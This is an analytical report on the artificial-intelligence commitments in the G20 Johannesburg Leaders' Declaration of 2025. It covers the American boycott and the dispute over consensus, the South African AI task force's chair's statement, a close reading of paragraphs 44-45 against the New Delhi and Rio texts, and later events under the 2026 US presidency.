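# The AI Commitments in the G20 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration of 2025

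## The Johannesburg summit, the American boycott and the adoption of the declaration

The G20 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration is the joint text of the G20 summit held in South Africa on 22 and 23 November 2025, the first in Africa. It has almost 11,000 words and covers debt, energy, minerals, food and many other subjects. Paragraphs 44 to 47 concern artificial intelligence (AI). The United States stayed away from the summit and objected to any joint text, so the weight of these paragraphs depends in part on who agreed to the declaration.

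### How the G20 produces a declaration

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which joined in 2023. Its finance ministers have met since 1999 and its leaders since the 2008 financial crisis. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or voting rules. It works by consensus, which in practice means a text goes forward if no member blocks it.

The member that holds the G20 presidency chairs the group for a year from 1 December. It largely sets the agenda and, as Bloomberg (2025) noted, has wide latitude in inviting guests. South Africa held the presidency in 2025, the United States took it over for 2026 and the United Kingdom follows in 2027. The previous, current and next chairs form a "troika" that is meant to carry work over from year to year.

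Each leader appoints a sherpa, a personal representative who negotiates the summit text. Officials and ministers meet through the year in working groups and, if the presidency wants them, task forces (South Africa set one up on AI). They send their results to the sherpas, who argue over the draft line by line. The text tends to grow as members add their concerns. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20’s 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, counted 7,770 words in the second draft, written after mid-October, and 10,940 in the final version.

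A leaders' declaration is not a treaty. Parliaments do not ratify it, no court hears complaints about it, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026), in *South Africa’s G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, attribute this to the lack of an authority above states that could enforce such promises. Kirton, who works at the G20 Research Group in Toronto, calls the commitments "politically binding". A government that has made a promise in front of its peers can expect them, and its critics at home, to bring it up again. Kirton's group grades members on a selection of commitments after each summit. Long-run compliance averages 71%, but the United States scored only 27% on the priority commitments from the 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro. These scores measure compliance but cannot show that the promises caused it.

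G20 ministers had already agreed the G20 AI Principles in June 2019, under Japan's presidency, and leaders welcomed them at the Osaka summit. The principles are non-binding and draw on a recommendation adopted a month earlier by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Under the principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human-centred values and fairness, be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and be robust and safe. Those who build and run it should be accountable for how it works. The first Trump administration accepted the principles, as did China and Russia. A presidency that cannot get agreement on new AI language can therefore usually get members to accept a reference to the 2019 principles.

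### Why the United States stayed away

South Africa chose "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability" as the theme of its G20 presidency. The G20 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration (G20, 2025) links the theme to Ubuntu, an African philosophy translated there as "I am because we are".

American officials objected from the start to the theme South Africa had set for the G20's discussions. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, skipped the foreign ministers' meeting early in 2025. According to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, he argued that the theme was a euphemism for "DEI and climate change" (DEI refers to diversity, equity and inclusion policies) and amounted to "anti-Americanism".

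The larger grievance was with South Africa itself. When President Donald Trump announced in early November that no American official would attend, he cited "human rights abuses", according to the Belfer Center's *U.S. China Relations* page. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the underlying charges, which had been building since an executive order early in his second term. Trump accused the South African government of discriminating against the white minority, seizing its land and allowing a genocide of white farmers. He also objected to the genocide case that South Africa brought against Israel at the International Court of Justice, and to the country's alleged support for Hamas and ties with Iran.

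President Cyril Ramaphosa responded to the boycott by saying it was "their loss". His government blamed the charges on misinformation from fringe groups that represent white interests and have lobbied in Washington. The evidence largely supports the government. The Associated Press calls the genocide claim baseless. Violent robberies of white farmers happen, but they are a tiny share of the country's crime, and Black farmers and farmworkers are also victims. The land law that Trump cited allows expropriation without compensation only in rare circumstances and does not mention race, and the government has not yet taken any land under it. Opponents in South Africa are challenging the law in court, and South Africans of differing political views criticize the government for protecting farming communities poorly.

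Ramburuth and colleagues report that American officials still took part in the working group on trade during the year. Their think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice in Johannesburg, advised the South African sherpa team and sat in on negotiations. The United States was completely absent from the summit itself, which Kirton describes as the first full boycott of a G20 summit by a member and its entire government.

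### The last days of talks and the adoption

In addition to boycotting the summit, the United States opposed any outcome document presented as a G20 consensus without its agreement. American diplomats told the South African government this in the week before the summit, and said the most they would accept was a chair's statement, which the chair issues alone, usually because members could not agree on a joint text. Such a statement would have committed only South Africa. Ramaphosa replied that his country would not be bullied.

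The sherpas kept negotiating, and Ramburuth and colleagues put the extra time in the final stretch at 23 hours. They credit the result to the trust the South African team had built by being open about the process and giving every country a stake in it. Their closeness to that team is a reason to discount the praise somewhat, but they were also in a position to see what happened.

Argentina was the last difficulty. President Javier Milei, a close ally of Trump, did not attend, and Kirton attributes his absence directly to the American boycott. His foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, went instead and told the summit that Argentina could not endorse the declaration. He singled out its treatment of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. An early paragraph of the declaration calls for a just and lasting peace in Sudan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, "the Occupied Palestinian Territory" and Ukraine.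 The South Africans did not reopen the text. Ramburuth and colleagues describe an arrangement in which Argentina could voice its discontent at the summit while the declaration went ahead.

The leaders adopted the declaration on 22 November, at the start of the first session. G20 leaders more often do this towards the end of a summit, though in New Delhi in 2023 they also adopted their text on the first day. Early adoption helps when one government has asked for no declaration and another is unhappy with the draft, because it leaves two fewer days in which the agreement could collapse.

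Trump and Milei did not attend, nor did the leaders of China, Russia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia, though those five governments sent other representatives and backed the declaration. Only 67% of members were represented by their leader, the lowest share on Kirton's record.

The drafters dealt with the American absence in the first line. The Rio declaration of 2024 had begun with "We, the Leaders of the G20", while the Johannesburg declaration begins "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg". Ramburuth and colleagues confirm that this wording was meant to get around the missing member. Dropping "the" and adding a clause about attendance allows "We" to mean only the leaders who attended. Read strictly, however, the commas make the clause describe the G20's leaders in general, as if all of them had gathered. The sentence can therefore be read as introducing a declaration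 by the whole G20 or by only those present.

### Whether it was a consensus

American officials complained that South Africa had broken with the G20's practice of issuing only texts that every member accepts. This complaint has more merit than their reasons for the boycott. As well as staying away, the United States had explicitly objected beforehand to South Africa issuing a declaration without every member's agreement, so there was no consensus if consensus means that no member objects. The G20 had also previously recorded disagreements in texts that every member accepted. In Hamburg in 2017, the leaders' communiqué noted the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and in Bali in 2022, the leaders wrote that most members condemned the war in Ukraine while noting that there were other views. The Johannesburg text has no such passage on either the United States or Argentina.

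South Africa's defenders argue that a member who blocks a sentence during the talks is at least bargaining, and the others can offer it something. If a member could leave and still stop the rest from agreeing, it would have a stronger veto than if it had stayed, and would give nothing in return. On this view, the Americans gave up their say by leaving the talks. allAfrica's *What Africa Stands to Gain from the Historic G20 Leaders' Declaration* (2025) quotes Ramaphosa presenting the agreement as proof of "the value of the G20 as a forum that can facilitate joint action". Kirton, too, writes of a "consensus declaration" by all 20 of the other members.

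That last count is too generous, because the argument about absent members does not apply to Argentina, which attended and whose opposition allAfrica's report mentions in its first paragraph. South Africa has a narrower defence. In United Nations practice, a state may let a text pass by consensus and then dissociate itself from all or part of it, and the arrangement with Argentina looks much like that. Ramaphosa himself spoke of an overwhelming consensus, which is an odd phrase if consensus means unanimity.

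The G20 has hardly any written rules, and none of them settles the procedural question. The practical answer for the AI paragraphs is clearer. A declaration of this kind commits a government only if that government agrees to it, and 19 of the 21 members did. The United States, the home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, declined, as did Argentina, so nobody can hold the United States to the declaration's AI commitments.

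### The quarrel in 2026

Before the delegates had left Johannesburg, South Africa and the United States clashed over the handover of the G20 presidency. By custom, the outgoing host hands over to the leader of the next host country at the close of the summit. The Americans offered to send an official from their local embassy. South Africa refused to have its president hand over to someone it regarded as a junior official, and the two sides completed the formality at a government building some days later. Trump then announced on social media that South Africa would not receive an invitation to the 2026 summit, calling it "not a country worthy of Membership anywhere". He has said that the handover played a part in the decision.

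The declaration's closing paragraphs seem to have been written with the possible exclusion of a member in mind. The leaders commit themselves to a G20 that operates by consensus and lets every member take part in all its events, including summits, "on an equal footing" and "in accordance with international obligations". The last phrase presumably refers to a host's duty to let delegates in. In the next paragraph, the leaders undertake to work together under the American presidency. The equal-footing paragraph was most useful against a host that wanted to exclude a member, but the United States, the host in question, had refused to join the declaration.

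The United States began its presidency on 1 December 2025. LatestLY reported that Rubio accused the South African government of sabotage and hostility and promised to make economic growth the G20's core business again. NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026* listed the new presidency's themes as lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. The first sherpa meeting took place in Washington on 15 and 16 December without South Africa. Asianet Newsable's *US Hosts G20 Sherpa Meet Sans South Africa, Signals 'New G20' Era* (2025) reported that the African Union, Brazil, China and the European Union were among those that still sent representatives.

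The exclusion then extended to the rest of the G20 calendar. The Global Summitry Project's *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* found South Africa missing from the G20's official website and from the April 2026 meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, even though its finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, was in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. South Africa is still formally a member and, as the 2025 chair, part of the troika. The G20 has no procedure for expelling a member, but the host controls the invitations and can exclude one in practice.

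Germany has protested most visibly. In July, its foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, said that leaving South Africa out would remove an important African voice from the forum, according to Haberler's *Almanya, Güney Afrika'nın Aralık ayındaki G20 Zirvesi'ne davet edilmemesini eleştirdi* (2026). Chancellor Friedrich Merz also urged that South Africa be represented. "Obviously, Africa belongs at the table," he said in Berlin on 21 October, as translated in Channel Africa's *SA should be at G20 summit*. According to dpa-AFX's *Merz pocht auf Südafrikas Teilnahme am G20-Gipfel* (2026), he also described in that speech a "growth agenda" that his government had proposed to the Americans for the summit, which suggests that he was not considering staying away.

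Merz's appeal had no visible effect. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) reports that the American guest list at the end of October left out South Africa and added Poland. By then South Africa had largely stopped asking for an invitation. Its ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, told the Cape Town Press Club on 26 October that the country had moved on and was already talking to the British about 2027. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) adds that South Africa still planned to attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington in November.

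The Miami summit is set for 14 and 15 December 2026, at Trump's golf resort in Doral. In early December Bloomberg reported that the heads of the IMF and the World Bank would not be invited, a story relayed by The News International's *United States’ G20 summit sees an unexpected twist over IMF attendance* (2026). *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026) added the United Nations to the list and reported that the administration was cutting the summit down. The cuts apply only to international organisations. Trump told reporters on 4 December that 14 or 15 additional countries were coming. *The Rules of Trump’s G20 Depend on Who’s Asking* (Averre, 2026) reports that the countries invited include the non-members Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Singapore and Vietnam, and that the administration wants to make Poland a permanent member. Vladimir Putin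 has also been invited. South Africa's government maintains that the country remains a full member and will take its seat again at the British summit in 2027.

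## The task force on AI and its failure to reach a joint text

Two months before the Johannesburg summit, the United States had already pressed for a chair's statement instead of a joint G20 text. G20 digital ministers met in Cape Town on 29 September 2025, and a new task force on AI held its own ministerial meeting there the next day. South Africa had set up the task force for its presidency and hoped it would end the year with a declaration by all members. Both meetings ended with statements by the chair alone.

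### Why South Africa wanted a separate task force

Most of the G20's talks on AI had already taken place in its Digital Economy Working Group, which brings together officials from digital and communications ministries. A year earlier, under Brazil's presidency, the group's ministers had agreed on the G20 (2024) ministerial declaration of Maceió, which also dealt with AI and inequality. South Africa kept AI on the group's agenda as the last of four priorities, after internet access, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) and small businesses. The G20's issue note for the year, *Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)*, set out plans for workshops on AI and inequality and on deepfakes, as well as a toolkit and a set of guidelines on access to data.

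Timcke's *G20 Task Force 3* reproduces the concept note in which South African officials proposed a second body alongside the working group, which they did not criticise. They wanted to treat AI together with data governance, meaning the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share, use and profit from data. This work would cover both halves of the G20, one run by the sherpas and the other by finance ministers and central banks. AI was coming up in the groups on employment, education, trade and agriculture, and a group of digital ministries had no authority over those.

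There was also a political reason. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the South African presidency, said in November 2024 that the task force would bring Africa's priorities into the international discussion of AI governance (SAnews, *SA to advocate for transformative policies during G20 presidency*, 2024). In the concept note, officials warned that poorer countries could end up supplying data and cheap digital labour while importing the finished products. They listed market concentration among the barriers these countries face, and called for a move away from an "exploitative model of data ownership" towards community control and a fairer division of the value of data. These were ambitious demands for a forum in which the United States, China and the European Union all have to agree.

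Under the concept note, the task force was to launch an AI for Africa Initiative, create an advisory facility on technology policy, hold high-level workshops and collect the AI results of the other working groups in a high-level statement. The statement was meant to commit the G20 to developing and spreading ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI. South Africa and its partners could do most of the other tasks with willing members, but a commitment by the whole G20 needed every member's consent.

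### The meetings of 2025

The task force held its first meeting online on 25 and 26 February, chaired by Alfred Mashishi, a deputy director-general at South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, all G20 members welcomed the initiative. The page's wording on this point reads like an official summary.

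The second meeting was in Gqeberha, in the Eastern Cape, in April. Delegates discussed the terms of reference, how to align data standards, and AI training for public officials. In his speech *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development*, the deputy minister, Mondli Gungubele, presented the task force as a response to the "fragmented approach" in international AI governance.

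By the third meeting, in Limpopo, Gungubele was calling the task force the "nerve centre" for AI across every G20 working group. Its members would map where AI affected the other groups' subjects and make sure the G20 used the same language on AI everywhere. His only practical example, in *3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*, was a hackathon proposed by the tourism group. He still expected a ministerial declaration. Harmse reports in *G20 Task Force Three* that the task force held three major workshops over the year, on data governance, ethical uses of AI and AI in science.

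Much of the drafting and research came from "knowledge partners", outside organisations that the presidency asks for papers, workshops and policy proposals. The task force's partners included UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's labour and development agencies and its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the OECD, the African Development Bank, the University of Pretoria and Research ICT Africa. Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank on digital policy, also worked with the working group. In July it warned of "pressure points" in the working group's talks, especially over regulating advanced technologies. Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025) attributes these to "geospatial tensions", presumably meaning geopolitical tensions.

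### What the chair's statement contains

The G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the statement of 30 September, is seven pages long including its annex. Most of its sentences report what "the meeting" noted, recognised or encouraged. The chair records support for a "risk-based" approach, in which more dangerous uses of AI face stricter rules, and for policies that also favour innovation and development. The statement refers to the G20 AI Principles and to two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one on safe AI and one on helping countries build their skills.

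The declaration's single sentence on regulation affirms that "jurisdictions are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", as long as they respect international law and the other legal rules that apply to them. Governments already had this power, so the sentence's value is political. A government under pressure from a trading partner or a technology company to drop an AI law could cite it. But the sentence does not require governments to regulate, so one that prefers not to gives up nothing by accepting it, and could even use it against proposals for binding global rules. A year later, under the American presidency, G20 innovation ministers meeting in North Carolina issued a joint statement that called on countries to refrain from regulations that would hinder companies' innovation, according to Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026).

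The chair then covers five themes, along with short passages on the AI for Africa Initiative and the UNESCO facility. The first theme is data governance, which the chair calls an "imperative" for trustworthy and equitable AI and which the annex covers in more detail. On the public sector, the chair reports support for using AI to improve services and make government more efficient, with respect for human rights, transparency and accountability. The chair adds that civil servants need digital skills as well as knowledge of their own field, but does not mention surveillance, which Gungubele had named as a risk in Gqeberha.

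The research theme covers cross-border cooperation, with better computing infrastructure, open datasets, training and funding. The chair says open-source software and shared data help local AI industries, provided that their owners make them available "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms". This wording, common in international texts on technology, reassures countries with large technology companies that they are not being asked to force those companies to hand anything over.

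The task force's statement discusses deepfakes under information integrity. Research ICT Africa, which wanted stronger regulation, had hosted a workshop on them with TikTok, South Africa's Information Regulator and researchers from C2PA, a group that develops a technical standard for tracing where an image or video came from. In the statement, participants only "considered" better detection and reflected on how AI applications and social media platforms might watermark and label synthetic content. The rest of the passage covers users' digital literacy and warnings from the media. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), the working group's statement from the previous day, has almost the same paragraph, but there "the G20 members" took part in the workshop, while in the task force's version only "some G20 members" did.

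The last theme is language. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had told delegates in Gqeberha that people speak more than 7,000 languages, but most AI models learn from a tiny fraction of them (*Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*). The chair calls good datasets in local and indigenous languages "essential". But collecting them can allow others to use a community's stories, recordings and traditional knowledge in their products without paying for them. The chair therefore asks for respect for local ownership, privacy and intellectual property, along with "fair remuneration", but also for room to innovate. The chair does not specify who would pay or what should happen if a community refuses.

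### The papers behind it

The African Union, the UN's digital office and Research ICT Africa wrote the paper on data governance priorities for equitable and sustainable AI. The statement's second annex summarises the paper and the workshop on the same subject. According to the annex, data governance should give more people access to good data for building AI and secure consent and compensation for those who hold rights in the data. The practical proposals include pools of local-language data at national, regional or international level, funded with public and private money, and more data sharing between governments, companies and civil society. Researchers and small firms should be able to use data on equal terms with larger competitors.

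The annex is milder than the concept note. It encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI projects "including where they extract data value", but does not suggest a levy or a legal duty. It also refers to "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as privacy, security and intellectual property are protected. Japan advocated the idea at the Osaka summit in 2019 and pushed for it again in Cape Town, according to the Digital Agency of Japan's *Result of the G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting in South Africa*. The idea does not fit easily with the community control that South African officials had called for in the concept note, and the annex does not reconcile the two.

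UNESCO contributed a toolkit on data governance that also covers synthetic data and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and stresses the role of data protection authorities. It is probably the G20 edition of a longer guide, the Broadband Commission's *Data Governance Toolkit* (2025), which UNESCO had worked on with the ITU, the UN Development Programme and the African Union. In the summer, CADE's *New data governance toolkit launched to support inclusive and ethical digital transformation* mentioned plans for such an edition. UNESCO also wrote a brief on training public officials and, for the working group, a separate toolkit on AI and inequality. An annex to the working group's statement contains guidelines on access to data for researchers and small businesses, and Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for access to data for researchers* reports a companion pilot in South Africa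 on African-language datasets.

Governments may use or ignore these papers. The chair says the meeting "noted" the data governance paper and the toolkit, which in diplomatic usage does not mean it approved them.

### Why the ministers issued no declaration

Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) gives the clearest account of how the working group's text failed. Officials met from 22 to 25 September to go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The Americans did not attend in person. In a virtual statement at the start, they disagreed with substantial parts of the draft, said they saw little value in negotiating it line by line and recommended a chair's statement. The other delegations went on to agree on a text. At the ministerial meeting on 29 September, the American representative "effectively vetoed" it, and South Africa issued it in its own name.

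No equally direct account exists of the task force's meeting the next day. In *RIA responds to G20 issue statements*, Research ICT Africa says that unnamed "key G20 Member States" did not support South Africa's agenda on AI and data. The United States is the obvious candidate, since it had just blocked a text that shares several passages with the task force's statement. The plural "States" suggests that at least one other member also withheld support.

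The published texts still show signs of a joint draft. The task force's statement includes the sentence "We will promote access to computing power in African countries," although by then that "we" could bind only South Africa. The working group's list of annexes still contains a comment from the European Union about a mismatch in the numbering. Japan, a participant, gave conflicting accounts of the result. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G20 Digital Economy Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) announced a "Ministerial Declaration", while its Digital Agency correctly reported chair's statements.

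This outcome was not unusual. G20 finance ministers had also ended their February meeting in Cape Town with a chair's summary, and an official quoted by TimesLIVE (2025) blamed the war in Ukraine for the difficulty of agreeing on joint texts. But South Africa had an alternative. At the 2024 Rio summit, SAnews reports, President Ramaphosa had introduced the idea of "sufficient consensus" from the talks that ended apartheid, which allowed negotiations to move forward without every party's agreement. His government accepted the American objection in September but not in November.

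### A "collapsed compromise"

Research ICT Africa calls the result a "collapsed compromise". It says that delegations, to reach agreement in the working group, watered down the passages on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of poorer countries, and reused wording from earlier presidencies. Once the United States rejected the text, South Africa no longer needed these concessions but had no opportunity to restore the stronger language. The cautious wording therefore remained, even though the text had only the authority of a chair's statement. Research ICT Africa helped write the original material, so it is not neutral about the cuts, but a comparison of the documents supports much of its complaint. For example, the working group's AI priority changed during the year from "equitable, inclusive and just" AI to "equitable, inclusive, trustworthy and sustainable" AI.

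According to the think tank Research ICT Africa, South Africa's agenda covered the whole chain of AI production, including the exploitation of workers who mine minerals, label data and moderate content, and the energy and water that data centres use. The think tank also objects to the dominance of "a handful of corporations in only two countries". None of this is in the task force's statement. The working group's statement has one sentence on reducing AI's impact on the environment, and nothing about miners, data labellers or the market power of AI companies.

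The presidency viewed the year much more favourably. In *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi told the group's ministers that they had made "tangible progress" and shown multilateral cooperation to be "not only possible, but powerful". That is hard to reconcile with the American veto. He had stronger evidence in the toolkits and guidelines he cited, which any government can use without American approval.

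The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also backed the task force's statement. It valued the recognition that countries may regulate AI, which it considers essential for fairness and accountability, and wanted the UN to keep a central role. But it also praised two things that the published version lacks, a call for the "equal participation" of all nations, where the final text has "meaningful participation", and a passage on biases and data inequalities. The South Centre was probably working from an earlier draft, in which case the task force's text, too, was weakened somewhat before publication. The leaders nevertheless welcomed the task force's work in November, as Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit* (2025) records.

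## What the declaration says about governing AI

The leaders welcome the task force in paragraph 44 of the declaration. Paragraphs 44 and 45 contain everything they wrote about governing AI in general, in five sentences and fewer than 200 words. Paragraphs 46 and 47 cover UNESCO's advisory facility and the AI for Africa Initiative, and paragraph 68 has a sentence on AI in finance.

### The wording, clause by clause

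In paragraph 44, a single sentence, the G20 leaders repeat that AI and other digital technologies can do good and reduce inequalities, welcome the task force's work, and commend South Africa for advancing the global discussion. The paragraph requires no action. The leaders neither attached the task force's statement nor repeated its main points, so their welcome does not make it a joint G20 text. The declaration does not include the line that jurisdictions are entitled to regulate AI, which the South Centre had valued.

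Paragraph 45 begins by reaffirming the G20 AI Principles and recalling what the two previous summits had said about digital technologies. It then makes the only promise of future action in the two paragraphs, that the leaders "will work to promote international cooperation and further discussions" to realise AI's potential, share its benefits equitably and reduce its risks. Every government that accepted the declaration shares this task, but it has no deadline, forum or intended result, so a government could cite almost any international conference on AI as proof of compliance. Sharing the benefits equitably is a more ambitious aim, but nobody could test whether it had been met without knowing which benefits the leaders meant and what share would count as fair.

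In the same sentence, the leaders recognise a need to include the voices of developed and developing countries. They do not say which body should include them, or who would pay for poorer countries to take part. A government left out of talks on AI could cite the clause in a complaint, but the clause would not entitle it to take part. South Africa, for example, could not use it to gain entry to the G20's meetings in 2026.

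The declaration lists twelve matters that "must be addressed" to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. They are human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias, privacy, data protection and data governance. "Must" is the strongest verb in the AI paragraphs, but the declaration does not specify whether the duty falls on governments, companies or the G20 as a whole. The list also mixes goals such as fairness with methods such as human oversight and problems such as bias. Read strictly, the declaration requires that regulation be addressed, which does not oblige anyone to regulate AI. A government with a detailed AI law and one that had decided against any such law could both say they had addressed regulation.

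The last sentence recognises the role of the United Nations, "alongside other relevant existing fora", in promoting cooperation on AI. The leaders give the UN no task and name no UN body. The other forums could include the OECD or the G20 itself, so members that disagree about where to negotiate AI rules could all accept the wording. Ramburuth and colleagues welcome the mention of the UN because they see it as a route to more democratic oversight of a field that China, the United States and the European Union dominate. They think the reference to other forums weakens this mention, and add that the UN has no AI rules it could enforce.

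In paragraph 68, the leaders support using AI, crypto-assets and related technology in finance while reducing the risks. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, issued recommendations on crypto-assets and reviewed how countries were applying them. The leaders welcome the review and encourage countries to follow the recommendations, but they cite no recommendations or review on AI.

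The declaration does not mention risks specific to the most advanced AI models, such as their use in cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The leaders did not ask developers to test their models before release or to report accidents, and they set no deadline, budget or procedure for following up on the AI paragraphs. The terms "safety" and "human oversight" are broad enough to cover some of this, but the declaration does not spell out these specifics.

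The leaders were more specific on other subjects. In paragraph 103, they adopted a target of cutting the rate of young people not in work, education or training by a further 5% from its 2024 level by 2030, and asked the International Labour Organization and the OECD to help monitor progress. A comparable AI commitment might have included a deadline for members to publish their rules on testing advanced models, with the OECD tracking which members had done so.

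### What changed since New Delhi and Rio

Most of paragraph 45 predates South Africa's presidency. The G20 leaders wrote the first version of the list in New Delhi in 2023, with eleven of the twelve items, and described the aim as "responsible" AI. In Rio a year later, they added data governance and replaced "responsible" with "safe, secure, and trustworthy". The Johannesburg declaration repeats the Rio sentence word for word. The clauses on the UN and on the voices of developing countries also come from Rio, with only the word "relevant" added to the UN clause. Ramburuth and colleagues dislike the reference to other forums, but it also predates Johannesburg, so it was not a concession made there.

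In both New Delhi and Rio, the leaders promised further discussions "on international governance for AI". In Johannesburg they promised further discussions but did not say on what. This is the most important cut, and Ramburuth and colleagues do not mention it. They credit the declaration with reinforcing inclusive global governance of AI, but in the AI section the word "governance" appears only in the phrase "data governance". The cut may have been a concession to governments that want no international rules on AI.

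One cut went against supporters of light regulation. The leaders in New Delhi and Rio had favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. In New Delhi they described this as maximising AI's benefits while taking the risks into account, and in Rio they put limiting the risks first. In Johannesburg the leaders dropped this wording and no longer stated a preference for any kind of regulation. They also left out Rio's reference to generative AI and its reaffirmation of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI.

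Ramburuth and colleagues single out the loss of Rio's language on the digital divide and on workers. They are partly right about the digital divide. In Rio's AI section, the leaders acknowledged growing digital divides within and between countries and called for help in building developing countries' AI skills and institutions. The Johannesburg AI section has no such general call. But in paragraph 108, under a different heading, the leaders renewed earlier commitments to bridge digital divides, including a promise to halve the gap between women and men by 2030, and to support digital infrastructure in developing countries. Paragraph 110 also mentions digital access in education. The declaration therefore still covers the digital divide, but mainly in terms of internet connections, and doesn't link it to who can build or use AI. Paragraph 47 partly fills this gap for Africa, but poorer countries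 in Asia and Latin America got nothing comparable.

The Johannesburg leaders discussed labour rights and decent jobs in the section on industrialisation but did not connect them to AI. The Rio leaders had devoted a paragraph to AI at work, in which they warned of risks to workers' rights and well-being, encouraged companies to consult staff when introducing digital technologies, and welcomed a decision by labour ministers to write guidelines on AI in the workplace. The Johannesburg leaders did not report what had become of those guidelines.

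### How firm the promises are

Kirton reports 195 commitments in the Johannesburg declaration, compared with 174 in Rio and 242 in New Delhi. Ten of the 195 are on the digital economy. He rates 70% of all 195 as weak, largely because the leaders promised to continue what they were already doing. He also finds that very few of the commitments require anyone to monitor or report on progress.

The high total of commitments gives little information about AI governance. Kirton's group defines a commitment as a specific and collectively agreed promise of future action towards an identified target (Wu and Kaur, 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*). In paragraphs 44 and 45, only the promise to cooperate comes close to meeting this definition, and its target is hard to identify.

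The group also compared the declaration with goals that its analysts had written before the summit in the style of a communiqué. On AI, they had hoped for a commitment to governance frameworks that ensure transparency, accountability and fairness. Kaur and Wu (2025), in *2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met*, gave the "must be addressed" sentence a C+ against this goal. They gave the promise to cooperate a C, but they had matched it with a goal about partnerships for digital entrepreneurs, so that grade barely assesses AI policy. They gave the promise on connectivity an A+. The grades measure how closely the text resembles what the analysts wanted, not what governments did afterwards.

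Ramburuth and colleagues counted 27 uses of "voluntary" in the Johannesburg declaration, compared with eight in Rio and 30 in New Delhi. Johannesburg has the highest rate, at about 2.5 uses per thousand words, compared with 2.1 in New Delhi and 0.9 in Rio. They see a slight softening since Rio. The word appears twice in paragraph 47, which deals with contributions of money and technology, but not in paragraphs 44 or 45. Those two paragraphs don't ask governments to do anything definite, so governments have little reason to call the duties in them voluntary.

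Danny Bradlow, a senior research fellow interviewed in The Conversation's *South Africa's G20 presidency* (2025), called the year a great diplomatic success. But he described the declaration as "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable", a passage that Ramburuth and colleagues quote. He acknowledged that summit texts are often general, but considered this one an extreme case. His criticism fairly describes the paragraphs on AI governance.

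Defenders of the declaration put more weight on the circumstances. Kirton calls Johannesburg the G20's most severe stress test and says the forum "survived and thrived". Ramburuth and colleagues, who are more critical of the content, point out that eight members held national elections in 2024 and 2025 and that four of them moved to the right, which made alliances unstable. In those conditions, getting China, India, Japan and the European Union to repeat an agreed list of concerns about AI had some value. A diplomat quoted in allAfrica's *On Paper, It Was Africa's G20* described the G20 as a "ginger group", meant to push bodies such as the UN and the World Trade Organization to make decisions. Negotiators in those bodies can quote a sentence that the G20 has repeated three years in a row.

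This is a good defence of the repetition but a weaker defence of the cuts. The Johannesburg declaration drops the phrase on international governance that negotiators could quote from the Rio declaration, which the United States had also accepted.

There is no compliance score for the AI promise that could settle the argument. Kirton's group scores members −1, 0 or +1 on each commitment it assesses and converts the averages into percentages. It assessed 13 of the 174 commitments from Rio, none of them on AI. The closest to AI, on the transparency of digital platforms, scored 79%, above the overall average of 70%. The group published those results on 18 November 2025, four days before the leaders met in Johannesburg. It does not appear to have published a report on the Johannesburg commitments by early December 2026. When it does, it may not assess the AI promise, because it looks for commitments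 whose performance it can measure.

### The Chapel Hill statement and the Carolina Principles

The Johannesburg leaders left the question of regulation open, and G20 innovation ministers took it up under the American presidency. They met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026 and issued the G20 (2026) Innovation Ministerial Statement. The statement is much longer than the Johannesburg paragraphs and covers innovation policy, AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains.

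Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, announced that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The count is correct if it includes the European Union and the African Union and leaves out South Africa. The ministers' statement opens with "We, Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", much like the first line of the Johannesburg declaration. Unlike that line, it has no comma before "who", so "we" clearly means only the ministers who came.

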